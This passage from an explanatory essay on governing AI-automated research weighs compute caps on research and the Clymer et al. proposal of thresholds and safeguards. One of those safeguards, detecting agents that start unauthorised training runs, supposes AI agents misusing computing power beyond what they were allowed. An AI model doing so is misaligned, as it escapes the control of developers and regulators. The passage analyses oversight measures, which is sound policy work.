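If labour and compute are strong complements, the cap also limits growth, however capable the AI becomes. Under Cobb-Douglas, it only slows growth. A regulator could tighten the cap in response, but a lab could compensate with more AI labour. In the production function Tadepalli used, a lab that lost half its research compute could restore its old rate of software progress by increasing labour by about 76 percent.

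Better-chosen experiments would weaken the cap further, because they let a lab learn more from the same chips. A regulator also has to decide which computing work counts as research. The agents that write a lab's experiments may run on the same machines that serve its customers, and a lab could describe some experiments as product testing. The spending shares have the same classification problems, but here someone can at least inspect a job and see what the chips did.

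A compute cap does not distinguish between harmless and dangerous research. Without an exemption, researchers studying how to control AI would compete for the same limited chips as those trying to make it more capable. An exemption would create another boundary to enforce, since understanding a model often helps people improve it. A cap alone also does not keep people in charge of the AI labour that remains.

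### Thresholds for automated research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025) focuses instead on human control over AI development. In 2024, a group of international scientists had called for a red line under which no AI system should be able to improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues thought it was unclear what meaningful approval would require, and proposed four safeguards linked to two thresholds.

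The first threshold is reached when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. Developers should then keep a thorough understanding of how they train and test their systems, even as AI takes over more of the work. They should also be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs, and quickly tell their governments about any potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research.

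The second threshold applies when AI could rapidly and autonomously improve until it has catastrophic capabilities. By then, developers should have security that can stop outsiders and their own staff from stealing critical AI software. This threshold depends on how AI could improve in the future, so a lab can cross it even if AI contributed little to last year's gain.

These thresholds avoid most of the attribution problem, but the word "accelerate" still raises part of it. Showing that AI has significantly accelerated development requires comparing the lab's pace with what it would have been without AI. That takes the removal measure, but it doesn't require dividing credit among AI, people and compute. "Automate" is easier to check, because an inspector can look at which tasks agents carry out and which decisions people still make.

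The proposal gives up precision, since a company and a regulator could disagree about what "significantly" means and therefore about when the first threshold applies. It also gives up direct control over speed. A lab could satisfy all four safeguards and still improve its models several times as fast as before, leaving everyone outside the lab less time to prepare.
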